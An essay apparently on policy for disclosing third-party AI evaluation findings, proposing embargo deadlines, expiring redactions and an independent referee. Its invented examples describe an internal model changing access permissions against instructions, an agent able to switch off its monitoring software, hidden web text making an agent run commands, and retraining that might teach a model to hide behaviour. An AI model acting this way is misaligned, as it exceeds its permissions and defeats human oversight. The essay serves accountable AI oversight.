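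Readers need to know how an evaluator reached its conclusion, but publishing some details would spoil the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or make the evaluation less valid. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the others, which could be a sign that a developer trained a model to do well on the test. An evaluator could publish harmless questions once it has stopped using them.

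*Evidence* is the hardest layer, because the facts that companies regard as their most valuable secrets can be the ones outsiders need to judge a model's risk, as a person familiar with past dealings says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Expiring redactions would help most here. For example, a redaction could lapse after a year unless the developer persuaded an independent referee to renew it. If task horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so by then most of the evidence would describe a model far behind the newest ones.

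Publication can't be undone, however. Apollo Research (2023) gave this as its reason for erring on the side of caution in unclear cases, and it worried, among other things, that its research might speed up AI progress without making AI proportionally safer. Irreversibility is a good reason to check each item before its redaction lapses, but a poor reason to keep everything secret, since publication will be just as irreversible in ten years. If the developer has to justify each renewal, it will probably stop renewing redactions of less important information.

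Someone also has to keep the evidence until confidentiality ends. Charnock and colleagues note that a court may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports or unredacted documents that a company has shared with evaluators, which could discourage companies from sharing them. The developer could keep the only copy while the evaluator publishes a hash of it. Anyone who later received the file could use the hash to check whether it had changed, but not to recover a file that the developer had deleted.

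Working instructions for exploiting a software flaw become less dangerous once users have a patch, so they can be published on a set date. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous will still be dangerous in five years. For these, requiring high confidence that sharing is safe, as the Frontier Model Forum does, makes more sense than a deadline. A referee could review the decision to withhold them at fixed intervals, without presuming that they will eventually be published.

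### A sample rule and three invented findings

The following rule is only an illustration, to show how the parts might fit together.

1. The embargo starts when the evaluator sends its first written report to the developer.
2. On day 7 the evaluator publishes a notice.
3. On day 30, or when the developer releases the model if that is sooner, the evaluator publishes its conclusion and method.
4. On day 90 it publishes the evidence. The developer can redact only categories agreed in advance, and each redaction lapses after a year unless the referee renews it.
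5. Details that would help somebody cause serious harm have no date. The referee decides which details these are and reviews them once a year.

Suppose evaluators report three findings on 1 March 2027. First, hidden text on a web page can make a public AI agent run commands on its user's computer. Second, a model used only inside the company changed the access permissions on a shared system in 14 of 2,000 tasks, although its instructions forbade this. Third, an unreleased model, tested without its safeguards, outperforms specialists on questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

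| Date | Security hole in an agent | Internal model that disobeyed | Biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| 31 March | The agent obeys hidden text | The 14 cases in 2,000 tasks | The model outperforms specialists |
| 30 May | The full technique | Transcripts, with the company's code redacted | Overall scores for each group of questions |
| No date | Nothing | Nothing | The questions, answers and transcripts |

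The rule works for the security hole but isn't really necessary. Real agents have had similar flaws. CNA reports that METR and Redwood found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get past security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A developer can patch such a hole, but attackers can examine a public agent for themselves. Waiting until day 90 to publish the technique is therefore slow compared with the 30 days Project Zero plans to allow from 2028. If attackers were already using the flaw, even day 30 would be too late for a warning. The evaluator should treat this finding as an ordinary software vulnerability, with an ordinary disclosure deadline.

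The internal model suits the rule best. Outsiders can't exploit its behaviour, so publishing the conclusion on 31 March creates little risk. Customers who receive code from the company could check it more carefully, and rivals could look for the same behaviour in their own models. The finding would also be relevant to a claim that Apollo is now testing at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." Disobedience is not necessarily subversion, though, and the model may have misread its instructions. To judge, readers would need the transcripts, which would come out only on 30 May, probably with many redactions. By then the company might have replaced the model, so the evaluator should also test the newer one, if it still has access, and publish the result.

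The rule fails for the biological finding. There is no patch to write, so a deadline can only push the developer to restrict access sooner. Defenders may need far more than 30 days to prepare, and publishing the conclusion could attract thieves. For a finding like this, the evaluator should tell the government and trusted defenders at once and wait to publish the conclusion until the developer releases the model. If the developer never releases it, the referee would have to decide when publication was safe, and the embargo would again be open-ended, with a different person in charge.

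Even so, the evaluator can publish something useful when confidentiality ends. SecureBio reports overall statistics and withholds hazardous material. To decide what is hazardous, it consults either a published list of what models should refuse to answer or experts from universities, civil society and governments. Developers can't redact results just because they are unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers still have to take the results on trust, but a second evaluator could repeat the test under the same secrecy so that the public doesn't have to rely on one organisation.

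### Rushed and cosmetic fixes

A deadline encourages developers to have a fix to announce when a finding comes out. Some quick fixes are good. Charnock and colleagues report that during a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR researcher found a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Fixes to a model's behaviour are harder to verify, especially if the behaviour is rare.

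Suppose the developer retrains the model that broke its instructions in 14 of 2,000 tasks (0.7%), sees no violations in 200 more tasks and declares the problem solved on 31 March. If the retraining had done nothing, the chance of 200 clean tasks would be 0.993 to the power of 200, or about one in four. The developer would need 427 clean tasks in a row to get that chance below 5%, and the tasks would have to resemble the ones in which the problem appeared. The retraining might also have taught the model to avoid this one command but not others like it, or to hide what it was doing.

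The sample rule reduces the temptation a little, because the evaluator publishes on the same day whether or not the developer has fixed anything, but a developer would still like the news coverage to say the problem is solved. Outsiders can test a software patch themselves, but the evaluator is the only outsider who can test a fix to an internal model. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary in October 2026. The published conclusion should therefore state whether the evaluator has retested the model or is repeating the developer's claim. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have continuous access partly for this reason, since an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't check whether a fix still works in the next version.

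### Findings without a date

A deadline can also distort a developer's priorities. Suppose an evaluator has reported a minor fault in a chatbot and will publish it on 31 March. On 20 March the developer's staff discover that an internal agent can switch off the software that monitors it. The second problem is much more serious, but it has no deadline because no outsider knows about it. If the same engineers have to fix both, the company may be tempted to start with the chatbot. Software vendors have given Project Zero's reports priority over others, and an AI developer's most serious problems may be even less visible to outsiders.

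The developer could leave the chatbot unfixed and explain why, but it could hardly mention the internal agent without revealing a flaw it had not yet fixed. One solution might be to grant an extension on the chatbot if the developer reports the agent's flaw to the evaluator. That report would start a separate embargo with its own deadline, so a company that invented a more serious problem to gain time would have to explain it publicly a month later.

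### Who should grant extensions?

A deadline doesn't bind the developer if the developer can extend it. The evaluator is a better choice to decide on extensions, and Project Zero has shown that a finder can enforce deadlines strictly. But Project Zero doesn't depend on vendors for access. An evaluator that wants access again next year would find it hard to refuse an extension, and the developer would know that.

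A company's board has the authority to decide whether the public should wait longer, but it isn't independent, because it has much the same interest in silence as the managers. The same is true of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will hear disputes over redactions in Transluce's assessment. Charnock and colleagues would send serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar oversight body, and in the longer term to the government. That makes sense when the aim is to get the company to act.

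The referee in the sample rule should therefore be someone who isn't paid by the developer and doesn't need its permission to work. A government agency might qualify, and so might a coordinator like CERT/CC if it had staff who understood AI models. The developer and the evaluator would have to choose the referee before the evaluation begins, because once there is a finding they will disagree about who is neutral.

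The grounds for an extension should be narrow. A developer might deserve 14 more days if it can give a date for the repair, or longer if several developers share a flaw and one of them has only just heard of it. A coming product launch or share sale is not a good reason, and neither is a dispute over the facts, since the evaluator can publish the developer's objections next to the finding. If the referee publishes each extension with its length and a short reason, outsiders can judge whether the deadline is firm. Five extensions in 12 years would suggest that it is, but five in the first month would suggest that it is too short or that the referee is too generous.
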